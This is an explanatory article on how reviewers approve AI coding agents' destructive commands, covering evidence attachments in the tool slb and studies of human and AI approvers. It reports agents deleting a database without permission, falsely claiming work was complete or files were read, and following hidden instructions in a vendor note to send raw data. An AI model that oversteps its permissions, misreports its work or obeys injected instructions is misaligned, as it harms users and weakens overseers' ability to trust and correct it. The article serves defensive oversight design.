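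Sometimes even a good summary won't fit the reading budget. If a command would delete 12 databases belonging to five teams, the reviewer may need a separate page of evidence for each database. The owner should then consider splitting the command into several requests instead of raising the limit. Terraform can destroy selected resources with the `-target` option, but slb's README lists such commands as dangerous instead of critical, so each one needs only one approval instead of the original's two. An owner who wants to keep the second reviewer also has to change the pattern that classifies these commands.

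## How attachments can be incomplete, outdated or misleading

An attachment can be short, readable and well within slb's limits and still lead a reviewer to the wrong decision. Suppose an agent asks to run `DROP TABLE users` and attaches evidence that the table has 12 rows. That evidence could have any of four faults:

| Fault | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False content | The agent typed "12 rows" into a file without querying the database, which has 48,000 | Take the number directly from the database |
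| Selected content | The table has 12 rows, but the agent left out a query showing that all 12 users logged in this morning | Decide in advance which results a request must include |
| Wrong target | The 12 rows are in the test database, but the command will run on the production one | Make the attachment show which database answered |
| Outdated content | The table had 12 rows at 9:00, but a colleague imported 48,000 customers at 11:00 | Repeat the query just before the command runs |

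Fixing one fault in an attachment doesn't fix the others. For example, an agent can't easily invent output that comes straight from a database, but the output can still come from the wrong database or be two hours old, and the reviewer sees "12 rows" either way.

### False accounts from the agent

In July 2025, an AI agent made by Replit, whose tool builds software from a user's descriptions, deleted a database without permission. Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, described the incident on X. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the agent told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but Replit's saved "checkpoints" made it possible to reverse the deletion. A Replit spokesperson said the agent had "hallucinated", meaning it had made a plausible statement with nothing to support it.

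The agent made this claim after the deletion, so no approval depended on it. But whether anyone can restore the data is one of the main things a reviewer needs to know, and an agent that gets this wrong after a deletion can also get it wrong before one. If the agent wrongly says the data can't be restored, a reviewer might block an action that should have been approved, or someone might spend days rebuilding data they already have. Wrongly saying the data can be restored is more dangerous because it makes an unsafe approval look reasonable.

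Replit's fix made the agent search the company's documentation before answering. That would probably have prevented this mistake, but documentation only describes what a service can do in general, not whether a usable checkpoint of one customer's database exists. To check that, a reviewer needs a dated list of checkpoints.

Agents often give false accounts of ordinary programming work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written about their own work in real conversations with developers. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the agent's earlier messages and tool records, and another checked the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent hadn't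 tested it.

Some of the mistakes were simple. One agent added four files to a folder of six and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. Its records included a folder listing that showed ten files, so anyone who had seen the listing could have corrected the number.

Real evidence can also make a false conclusion more convincing. Another agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for its host program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should "start normally". When the user tried it with the real program, it hung. Attaching the test output would have made the agent's claim look better supported, even though the test didn't use the real program.

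The 37% comes from reports on finished work, which usually make more claims than a request to run one command, so it doesn't estimate how many action requests contain false evidence. The consequences also differ. In a separate set of cases where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem, dealing with it took a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. If the false claim had been the reason for believing a deletion was safe, the correction would have come too late to prevent the deletion.

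Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, studied a case closer to the statement "I checked, and nothing uses this table". They asked agents running on 12 AI models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. Each set was small enough for the model to read in full. They then checked each agent's tool records to see which files it had opened, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

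By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). An AI judge sorted the agents' accounts of these incomplete reviews:

| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| It had read everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It hadn't read everything | 152 | 19.6% |

Asking an agent to disclose gaps isn't enough, because the prompts had asked agents to report how they scoped the review. The claim "I read every file" is also weak evidence. Even if all 366 agents that had read every file said so, 409 of the 775 claims of a complete review would have been false. The claim would therefore raise the chance that the review was complete from 32% to 47% at most.

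Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. The kind of misreporting varied by model. When its review was incomplete, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage 59% of the time but never stayed silent about the gap. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in 10% of its incomplete reviews and stayed silent in 66%.

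AI companies have started to track this. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's recent system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" as a misbehaviour. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents, the agents it delegates work to, without verifying them. A reviewer may therefore get a statement about a backup from an agent that didn't look for the backup itself.

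Another AI model can catch many of these errors if it has the records. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with what the agent did. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught only 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. An approval tool with access to the agent's full tool records, not just the request, could run a detector like this on the agent's justification and show the reviewer any claim that lacks support.

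### Should the reviewer read the agent's explanation?

If agents' accounts are so unreliable, it may be better not to show them to the reviewer. The AI approver in Claude Code works roughly this way. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or tool output. Anthropic describes it as "reasoning-blind by design".

Anthropic's design withholds the agent's reasoning from the approver because the agent could otherwise persuade it to approve dangerous actions, according to a summary by the security company Backslash Security. Without that reasoning, the approver has to compare what the user asked for with what is about to run. People can also deliberately manipulate approval prompts, which is another reason to be careful about what the approver reads.

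An agent's explanation can be misleading even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, a helper had suggested that part of an audio program might not be receiving any sound. The main agent then stated definitively in its final report that the part carried no audio, though nothing it had observed showed that this part was the cause. Someone who read only the report could not have known that the claim had started as a guess.

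An explanation can reveal a reason to reject a command. Suppose an agent wants to run `rm -rf ./data`. If the agent says it is removing test data it generated an hour ago, the reviewer can check when the files were created. If it says the disk is nearly full, the reviewer can see that it is trying to solve a problem nobody asked it to solve. Without the explanation, the reviewer might not know what to ask.

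Hiding tool outputs also keeps useful information from the approver. If an agent ran `terraform plan -destroy`, Claude Code's approver would see that the agent had made a plan but not that the plan would destroy a database called `analytics`. Under the same rule, attachments in slb would lose most of their usefulness.

Caper, the system that gives commands a trial run, instead has its AI approver read tool outputs and the effects report. Under the instructions in *Shall We Approve?*, the approver must treat all of this as evidence and not follow any instructions inside it. As described earlier, the approver allowed more harm when it also read the dialogue. This isn't clear evidence that the agent persuaded it, because the dialogue contained more than the agent's explanation.

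A reasonable compromise is to treat the agent's explanation as a possible reason to reject a request, but not a reason to approve it. A stated aim that goes beyond the user's instruction is a good reason to reject. If the agent says a command is safe, the reviewer shouldn't approve on that basis until an attachment confirms it. The approval screen can help by showing the user's own words first, then the evidence, and finally the agent's explanation, so that the reviewer sees the facts before the argument for approval.

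### When silence should count against a request

An accurate attachment can still mislead because of what the agent left out. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting problems, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported that everything was clean, but a later check found a formatting error. Biome can print that summary even when it has found problems, and the agent's filter removed the lines that would have described them.

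An argument from economics suggests that reviewers should be able to deal with selective attachments by being suspicious of anything missing. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. They showed that, under certain conditions, these sellers will disclose what they know voluntarily, because buyers will assume the worst about anything left out.

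Suppose an agent wants a reviewer to approve a deletion, and the database's newest backup is equally likely to be one, two, three or four weeks old. The agent knows the backup's age and can prove it with a dated listing.

1. If the agent attaches nothing, the reviewer might assume an average age of two and a half weeks. An agent whose backup is one or two weeks old would do better by attaching the listing, so it does.
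2. The reviewer realises this. A missing listing now means that the backup is three or four weeks old, or three and a half on average.
3. An agent with a three-week-old backup would now do better by attaching its listing too.
4. The only agent left with nothing to gain is the one whose backup is four weeks old, so the reviewer can treat silence as proof of the worst case.

The argument depends on several premises, and each can fail for an action request:

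- The agent has the information. In the PocketOS case, the agent hadn't checked which environment the volume belonged to. It had nothing to hide, but its silence still concealed the most important fact.
- The reviewer can verify what the agent shows. This holds for output that the approval tool collects from the database itself, but not for a file the agent wrote.
- Showing the information costs nothing. If the listing takes 20 seconds to produce, slb's ten-second limit could keep it out of the request even when the backup is recent.
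- The agent wants approval and chooses its evidence with the reviewer's reaction in mind. An agent may simply forget to attach something that would have helped its case.
- The reviewer knows what the agent could have shown. Someone who has never used Terraform won't know that `terraform plan -destroy` exists, so they won't wonder why its output is missing.
- The reviewer treats silence as a warning. In slb's quick-start example the agent gives only a reason, so a reviewer may come to see requests without attachments as normal.

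The premise about what the reviewer knows probably fails most often. A database administrator would notice if a request to drop a table came without a row count, but might approve a Kubernetes deletion without realising that anything was missing, because they don't know what evidence a careful agent would have provided. AI reviewers know about more tools, but they also need to know which checks were possible in the particular project.

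### Clean results that don't mean much

Some attachments look reassuring whether or not the command is harmful. Suppose an agent wants to run `git clean -fdx`, which deletes every file in a project folder that Git isn't tracking, including files it is set to ignore. The agent attaches the output of `git status`, which reads "nothing to commit, working tree clean". By default, `git status` doesn't list ignored files, so the output would be the same if the folder contained an ignored local database with a month of work in it. The right attachment is the output of `git clean -ndx`, which lists what the command would delete.

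The general rule follows from the calculation used earlier for a check that flags harmful commands. Let p be the chance that a command is harmful before the reviewer sees the attachment. Let a be the share of harmful commands that come with a clean-looking attachment, and b the share of harmless ones that do. After seeing a clean attachment, the chance of harm is

pa / (pa + (1−p)b).

If a and b are equal, this simplifies to p, so the reviewer has learned nothing from the attachment, although they may feel more confident after reading it.

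A good check can become nearly useless if the agent picks which result to show. The check in the earlier example flags 90% of harmful commands and 5% of harmless ones, and 2% of all commands are harmful. Now suppose that the agent can run several checks like this, that their errors are independent, and that it attaches one clean result if it gets any. Out of 10,000 requests, 200 are harmful:

| Checks the agent runs | Harmful commands with at least one clean result | Chance of harm after the reviewer sees a clean result |
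|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 82 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 130 | 1.3% |
| As many as it takes | 200 | 2% |

In that example, a reviewer should approve only if the chance of harm is below about 1%. A clean result is enough for approval if the agent ran only one check, but not if the agent picked it from ten results. The agent may do this without trying to deceive anyone. Programmers often rerun a failing test in case the failure was a fluke, and an agent that does the same will tend to attach the run that passed.

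To avoid misleading the reviewer, a request should show how many checks the agent ran and what each one found. A reviewer who knew that four out of five checks had flagged a command would reject it.

### Deciding in advance what to attach

A project's owner can prevent much of this selective attachment by listing which attachments each kind of command requires. Reviewers can then compare a request with the list and reject it if an attachment is missing, even if they don't know what evidence was available.

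Each rule should include a short statement of what the evidence doesn't cover. For example:

| Command | Required attachment | Not checked |
|---|---|---|
| `DROP TABLE` | Database name, server address, row count and date of the newest backup | Whether other programs use the table; whether the backup can be restored |
| `terraform destroy` | One line per resource, the plan's total and the full entry for each database | Resources that Terraform doesn't manage; whether anyone needs the data |
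| `kubectl delete` | Cluster name and a list of the objects to be deleted | Whether other programs depend on them |
| `git clean -fdx` | Output of `git clean -ndx` | What the listed files contain |
| `rm -rf` | Full path, number of files, total size and date of the newest file | Whether another copy exists |

The owner, not the agent, should write the last column. Agents in the file-review study rarely admitted what they hadn't checked, and the limits of a fixed query are the same every time. A list like this also discourages the reviewer from reading too much into a clean result. Caper similarly instructs its AI approver not to treat the absence of an observed network connection as proof of safety. The effects report also lists known uncertainties and marks any network response that came from a simulated service.

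Having the harness collect the evidence is even better, because with `--attach-cmd` the agent still chooses the command. An owner could take away that choice with a small script that takes a table name and a reason, files the request and always attaches the same query. The agent would use the script instead of calling slb directly. The owner should keep the script where the agent can't edit it, and reviewers should reject requests without the standard evidence.

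*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval interface that also relies on a recorder outside the agent and shows missing evidence as missing. In IT Brew, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends using ordinary scripts for critical tasks such as updating a database, because a script takes known steps and can record who ran it, when, on what, and what changed.

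Like slb's patterns, fixed rules only cover dangers that someone thought of in advance. When a command doesn't match any rule, the request should include a note that there is no standard evidence for it, so the reviewer knows to look more carefully.

### Evidence about the wrong target

In 28 of the 339 problem claims that Yang and colleagues classified (8%), the agent credited real information or work to the wrong source, object or version. These mistakes are hard to spot because the evidence is genuine.

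One agent sent a fix to a company's production system and reported that it was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it was for the old version of the code, which was still running. The new version hadn't started. If the agent had then asked to delete the old version, it could have attached a real health check from the production system, and a reviewer who approved the request would have shut down the only version that was running.

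In another case, an agent reported that its fix was already in a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a project. But that pull request had been merged into the project more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the fix existed only on the agent's branch. People often delete a branch after merging it, which here could have removed the only shared copy of the fix.

In both cases, comparing two identifiers would have exposed the mistake. Git gives every saved version of the code its own ID, so the reviewer could have compared the ID in the health check with the ID of the fix. An attachment should therefore include the most specific identifier available for its target, such as a version ID, a volume ID or a server address. A label like "production" or "latest" is less useful because it can refer to different things at different times.

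The reviewer also needs the attachment's provenance, meaning who or what produced it, from which source, and when. For command output, a useful record might look like this:

```text
Command:    kubectl --context staging get deployment web
Folder:     /home/dev/shop
Collected:  by slb, 7 October 2026, 14:02:11 UTC
Exit code:  0 (success)
Output:     complete, 214 bytes
```

slb's README doesn't specify which of these details the tool stores with an attachment. The agent can add some of them itself by attaching a command that prints the time and the target before the result, but a record that the tool writes automatically is more trustworthy. For a file such as `schema.sql`, the agent can attach the output of `git log -1 -- schema.sql`, which shows who last saved a version of it in Git and when. The provenance of a screenshot is harder to establish, which is another reason to prefer text for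 anything that depends on an exact name or time.

Even a complete and accurate provenance record shows only where the evidence came from. With such a record, the reviewer in the first example would still have needed to notice that the health check's version ID was the wrong one.

The command should also specify its target. Unlike a plain `kubectl delete`, `kubectl --context staging delete deployment web` specifies which configuration entry to use. The reviewer can then compare that entry with the one in the attachment, and slb won't run the command if the agent changes the entry in the command after approval.

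### What slb's hash and expiry times protect

slb detects changes to an approved command by using a hash, a short code computed from the command's text. If the agent changes `rm -rf ./build` to `rm -rf ./built`, the hash is completely different. slb computes the hash when the agent files the request and again just before the command runs, and it refuses to run the command if they don't match. slb uses SHA-256, a standard method for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

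A hash of the approved command can reveal changes to the command, but not to the system it acts on. If a reviewer approves deleting `./build` and a colleague then saves a week of results there, the command and its hash stay the same, and running the command deletes the results.

The hash probably doesn't cover attachments either. The README on Ecosyste.ms describes it only as a hash of the command, and an example for emergency use computes it from the command's text alone. If an attachment changed after approval, slb might still run the command. The two reviewers of a critical command could also have seen different evidence, and someone investigating an accident couldn't be sure what either had read.

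A tool could fix this by hashing each attachment on collection and storing the hashes with every approval. slb already signs reviews with a secret key for each session so that nobody can forge an approval. If the signature also covered the attachments' hashes, it would show exactly which attachments each reviewer was given. But a matching hash only shows that an attachment hasn't changed since the tool collected it, not that its content was true or is still current.

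slb's main protection against outdated decisions is that approvals expire after 30 minutes, or 10 minutes for critical commands. If an approval runs out before the command starts, the agent has to ask again. This stops an agent from using yesterday's approval today, but the evidence can be much older than the approval.

A request can also wait 30 minutes for an answer, which adds to this time. If a reviewer approves a dangerous command just before the request expires and the agent uses the approval just before that expires, an attachment made when the agent filed the request will be an hour old. For a critical command, it could be 40 minutes old, or older if the request has been escalated. In 40 minutes, a shop that takes 20 orders a minute would add 800 orders. The expiry time also doesn't account for the age of a file that the agent saved the day before and then attached.

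### Checking again just before the command runs

The saved Terraform plans described earlier are a partial solution. If a colleague has used Terraform to add a server since the agent saved the plan, Terraform detects that its state file has changed and rejects the plan as stale. Running `terraform destroy` after approval, rather than applying the saved plan, could delete the new server, which the reviewer never saw.

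This protection covers only changes to Terraform's records, not to the data inside the resources. If a plan deletes a database and customers have added 800 orders since the agent made the plan, Terraform doesn't treat it as stale, and applying it deletes those orders too. Terraform also doesn't check the cloud provider again before applying a saved plan, so it can miss changes someone made by hand.

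A saved plan creates a new problem for slb's hash as well. If the approved command is `terraform apply destroy.tfplan`, the hash covers the name of the file but not what is in it. The agent could make a new plan with the same file name, perhaps because it thinks the old one is out of date, and slb would see the same command. The agent can prevent this by putting the file's own hash in the command, shortened here:

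`echo "3f1c...  destroy.tfplan" | sha256sum -c - && terraform apply destroy.tfplan`

The first part checks that the plan file still matches the hash, and the second part runs only if it does. Because slb's hash covers the whole line, changing the expected value requires a new approval. The reviewer also has to confirm that the attached text came from the plan file with that hash, which is easiest if the tool produces both together.

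The same approach works for facts about a live system. Suppose a reviewer has seen that the `users` table has 12 rows on a test server with the address 10.0.4.7. The agent could request approval for this command:

```sh
test "$(psql -At -c 'SELECT inet_server_addr(), count(*) FROM users')" \
  = "10.0.4.7|12" && psql -c "DROP TABLE users"
```

The command repeats the query and deletes the table only if the result is the same as before. This protects against a switched connection and new rows. If the result has changed, the agent has to file a new request with current evidence.

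An exact match is too strict for a table that changes every few seconds, because the command would never run. The owner could instead allow the deletion if the table has fewer than 20 rows, or if nobody has logged in for 30 days. The condition should check the fact that made the command acceptable. A row count alone would not show that someone had replaced 12 test accounts with 12 real ones.

A short gap also remains between the check and the deletion. For most commands it lasts a fraction of a second and probably doesn't matter. If it does, a programmer using PostgreSQL can lock the table, check it and drop it in a single transaction, so that no other program can change the rows in between.

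An approval tool could do much of this automatically by repeating every attached query after approval and comparing the new output with what the reviewer saw. If only a timestamp differs, the tool could go ahead, but if the row count has risen from 12 to 48,000, it should stop and ask again. The five checks that slb makes before running a command don't include this comparison, so for now the agent or the project's owner has to build it into the command.

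## What experiments show about people who review requests

Several studies from 2026 suggest that reviewers sometimes don't read attachments, and sometimes read them but approve the request anyway. In either case, even an accurate, current attachment is no use.

### Anthropic's test with a planted command

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on several plans would start in auto mode, where the AI approver described earlier reviews requests instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 people. A research vendor paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

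Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text was different, so approving it couldn't do any damage. The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's figures for how often the two disagreed give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
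|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either auto mode or the human reviewer could stop a command, together they would have blocked 943, only six more than auto mode alone. A second person wouldn't help much either. If two people reviewed a critical slb command and each independently caught 13.6%, together they would catch about 25%.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the planted prompt appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

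Anthropic tested its own product and used the results to justify a change it was making. Its post doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how many harmless ones auto mode blocked in the same test. That count matters because an approver that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also weren't risking their own files. But even if people protecting their own work rejected three times as many plainly dangerous commands, they would still approve about 59% of them.

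Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model classified 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence, because users choose their own mode and may base that choice on the task.

Despite these results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But reviewing one `terraform destroy` a week is very different from being a tester on a fiftieth prompt, and the experiment doesn't show how well people would do at the weekly review.

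### What a 97% approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the rate at 97% and suggested that many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, but we can't tell from the rate alone, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 requests are harmful, as in the earlier example of a check that flags harmful commands. These two reviewers have the same approval rate:

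| Reviewer | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and is slightly too cautious | 200 of 200 | 100 of 9,800 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 6 of 200 | 294 of 9,800 | 97% |

The approval rate also leaves out people who have stopped reviewing altogether, because commands that run without a prompt don't count as approvals. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

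Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to say no. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which is a much more common reason than danger. The planted command is better evidence of carelessness because there was a right answer.

### What developers say about their own reviewing

*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, run in August and September 2026. The survey asked how often they approve actions without close review, and covered seven types of action, including destructive or privileged commands. Most of the developers (130, or 64%) said they often did this for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services.

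Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote weren't much more careful about the agents' actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review requests more closely. Of the developers surveyed who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show whether the knowledge or the habit of approving without close review came first, so it doesn't establish that warnings make people careless.

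A more encouraging result for attachments is that developers who inspected diffs, which show the old and new versions of changed lines, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. These developers may be more careful in general, but then we might expect careful code reviewers to show the same pattern, and they didn't. The researchers leave for future studies the hypothesis that previewing a command's effects would lead to better decisions.

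These findings are people's reports of their own habits. Approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless, duplicate and possibly automated answers, so the sample may be unusual. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly found that how closely practitioners monitor agents depends on how risky the task feels and how much they trust the agent.

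### Fewer prompts may not be enough

If fatigue were the only problem, people should make better decisions when they see fewer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three permission designs on 113 people who don't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

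One group approved each action individually, and another had an AI model review the actions. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than the group that reviewed each action individually. The difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

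Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them later. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the study can't show why people approved more. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to cause the fatigue that Anthropic's testers seem to have had. Still, if an owner makes slb ask less often, reviewers may not use the extra attention well.

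### When an approved recipient gets the wrong file

Anthropic's planted commands were plainly dangerous. Hossain and colleagues studied requests that are harder to judge, because the action looks fine and the problem is in an earlier step.

In one paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's rule.

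The researchers' approval interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, gets its facts from a recorder that doesn't rely on the agent's account. The recorder logs each tool call with its actual inputs and effects. When the agent writes a file, the ledger links it to everything the agent read to make it, and to whatever those sources came from. If an agent makes file z from files x and y, then

origins(z) ⊇ origins(x) ∪ origins(y),

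which means that z inherits every origin of both files, even if the agent copied nothing from one of them.

In the invoice case, the reviewer can't judge the attachment only by where its data came from, because a proper file of totals also comes from the invoices. The reviewer needs to see the step in which the agent selected raw rows. The ledger highlights that step and shows one statement above the decision buttons, which says that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The user's original restriction appears at the top. The ledger doesn't label the request a violation, so the reviewer still has to notice that it conflicts with the restriction.

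### More facts and better arrangement

Eighty unpaid volunteers tested four interfaces, with 20 people using each. After two practice cases, each person decided on 12 requests, six harmless and six that violated the user's instructions. This produced 960 decisions, with 120 on harmless requests and 120 on violations for each interface.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe approvals | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
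|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged by the ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The first three rows show the effect of giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points, which is probably too large a drop to be chance, even with 20 people per interface. The study can't show which facts mattered most, because the third interface added both the user's instructions and the log. The instructions are only a line or two, so it would be useful to know how much they help on their own.

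The last two rows show the effect of arrangement, because the log and the ledger contain the same facts. People approved 39 of the 120 violations with the log and 29 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the ledger reduced approvals of violations by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may well be better than the log, but this study doesn't establish that. The evidence that the ledger saves time is a little stronger, with an estimated saving of about 5.4 seconds per decision and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

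More information also made people slightly more likely to reject harmless requests. *Shall We Approve?* found that showing an AI approver an action's predicted effects reduced harm but not rejections of harmless requests, while showing it the observed effects reduced both.

The earlier cost calculation gives a sense of whether the trade is worthwhile. With the same figures (2% of requests harmful, 1,000 minutes lost to an unsafe approval and 10 to a false block) and the error rates from this study, the average loss per request would be:

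- 11.8 minutes with the short description
- 9.6 minutes with the exact inputs
- 7.7 minutes with the log
- 6.2 minutes with the ledger

Rejecting everything would lose 9.8 minutes, so on these assumptions a reviewer who saw only the short description would do more harm than good. Compared with the short description, the log saves about four minutes per request and takes 22 seconds longer to read. Real error rates would probably be worse than the study's, because half of its requests were violations, and people who see one violation in 50 requests have much less reason to stay alert.

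The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory. The ledger made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such violations with either interface. A single sentence may be too short to explain that a file came from a second file, which came from a third, and a small diagram might work better.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements, which a real monitor can't guarantee. In a separate test without people, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported six as unknown. It caught 86.2% of the violations that depended on earlier steps when its records were complete, but only 63.8% when some events were missing. A reviewer who has learned to trust the ledger could easily approve a violation it misses. The researchers recommend testing whether people notice deliberately wrong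 summaries.

### Faster checking and false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's finished work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, the prototype described earlier. Accepting a wrong answer is only roughly comparable to approving a destructive command, but the studies show in detail how people use evidence.

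In the first study, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two in the cart.

The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

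People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Others were reassured just by the presence of evidence. One wrote that "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Some people didn't open all the screenshots when several supported the same point.

In the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record of the agent's actions. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and links to highlighted text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

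The counts in this table follow from the published percentages and averages:

| | Ordinary record | Checklist interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when they accepted one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

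People caught the same number of wrong answers with the new interface as without it. They caught them about 41 seconds faster but were more confident about the ones they missed. Neither difference is certain because there were so few participants. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The interface showed a tick whenever the agent claimed to have met a requirement, even if the claim was wrong. An approval tool that turned an agent's claim of "backup verified" into a green tick would have the same flaw.

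That may also explain why the Cumulative Consent Ledger didn't have this effect. People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The ledger's statements came from a recorder and were correct throughout the user study, whereas the ticks sometimes repeated the agent's mistakes. The tasks and participants differed too, so this is only a guess, but it fits the case for collecting evidence outside the agent.

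Good evidence doesn't guarantee a good decision. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people working with a coding agent in 71 cases with a silent defect, meaning a mistake that produces no error. One program handled refunds incorrectly, and rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily have shown it. Some participants saw evidence that revealed a defect and still failed to deal with it. Doing so required them to connect the evidence to the task's requirements, fix the code and check the fix.

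### What this means for attachments

The strongest practical lesson is to put the most important facts where the reviewer makes the decision. In the ledger study, the instructions and history were on the approval screen. In slb, reviewers have to run a separate command to see attachments, and by their fiftieth request they probably won't. The owner could add the user's instruction and one line of evidence to the notification, such as "production database, 48,000 rows".

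That line should state what a system returned, not whether the command is safe. A reviewer who sees "Newest backup: 3 October, 02:00" has to judge whether the backup is recent enough, but one who sees a green "Backup OK" may accept that judgement without checking it.

Most of what an agent does isn't worth attaching. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 records of agents completing web tasks. On average, an agent took 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were needed to check its answer. Their system picks out the relevant pages and lets people interact with them, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. In a study with 14 people, the system reduced the time and effort of checking for tasks that participants completed correctly.

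But the system's automatic selection missed about one in seven of the pages that human annotators considered relevant (it found 86.3%). A reviewer who sees only the selected pages might never learn about a missing one, which is a reason to keep the full record available.

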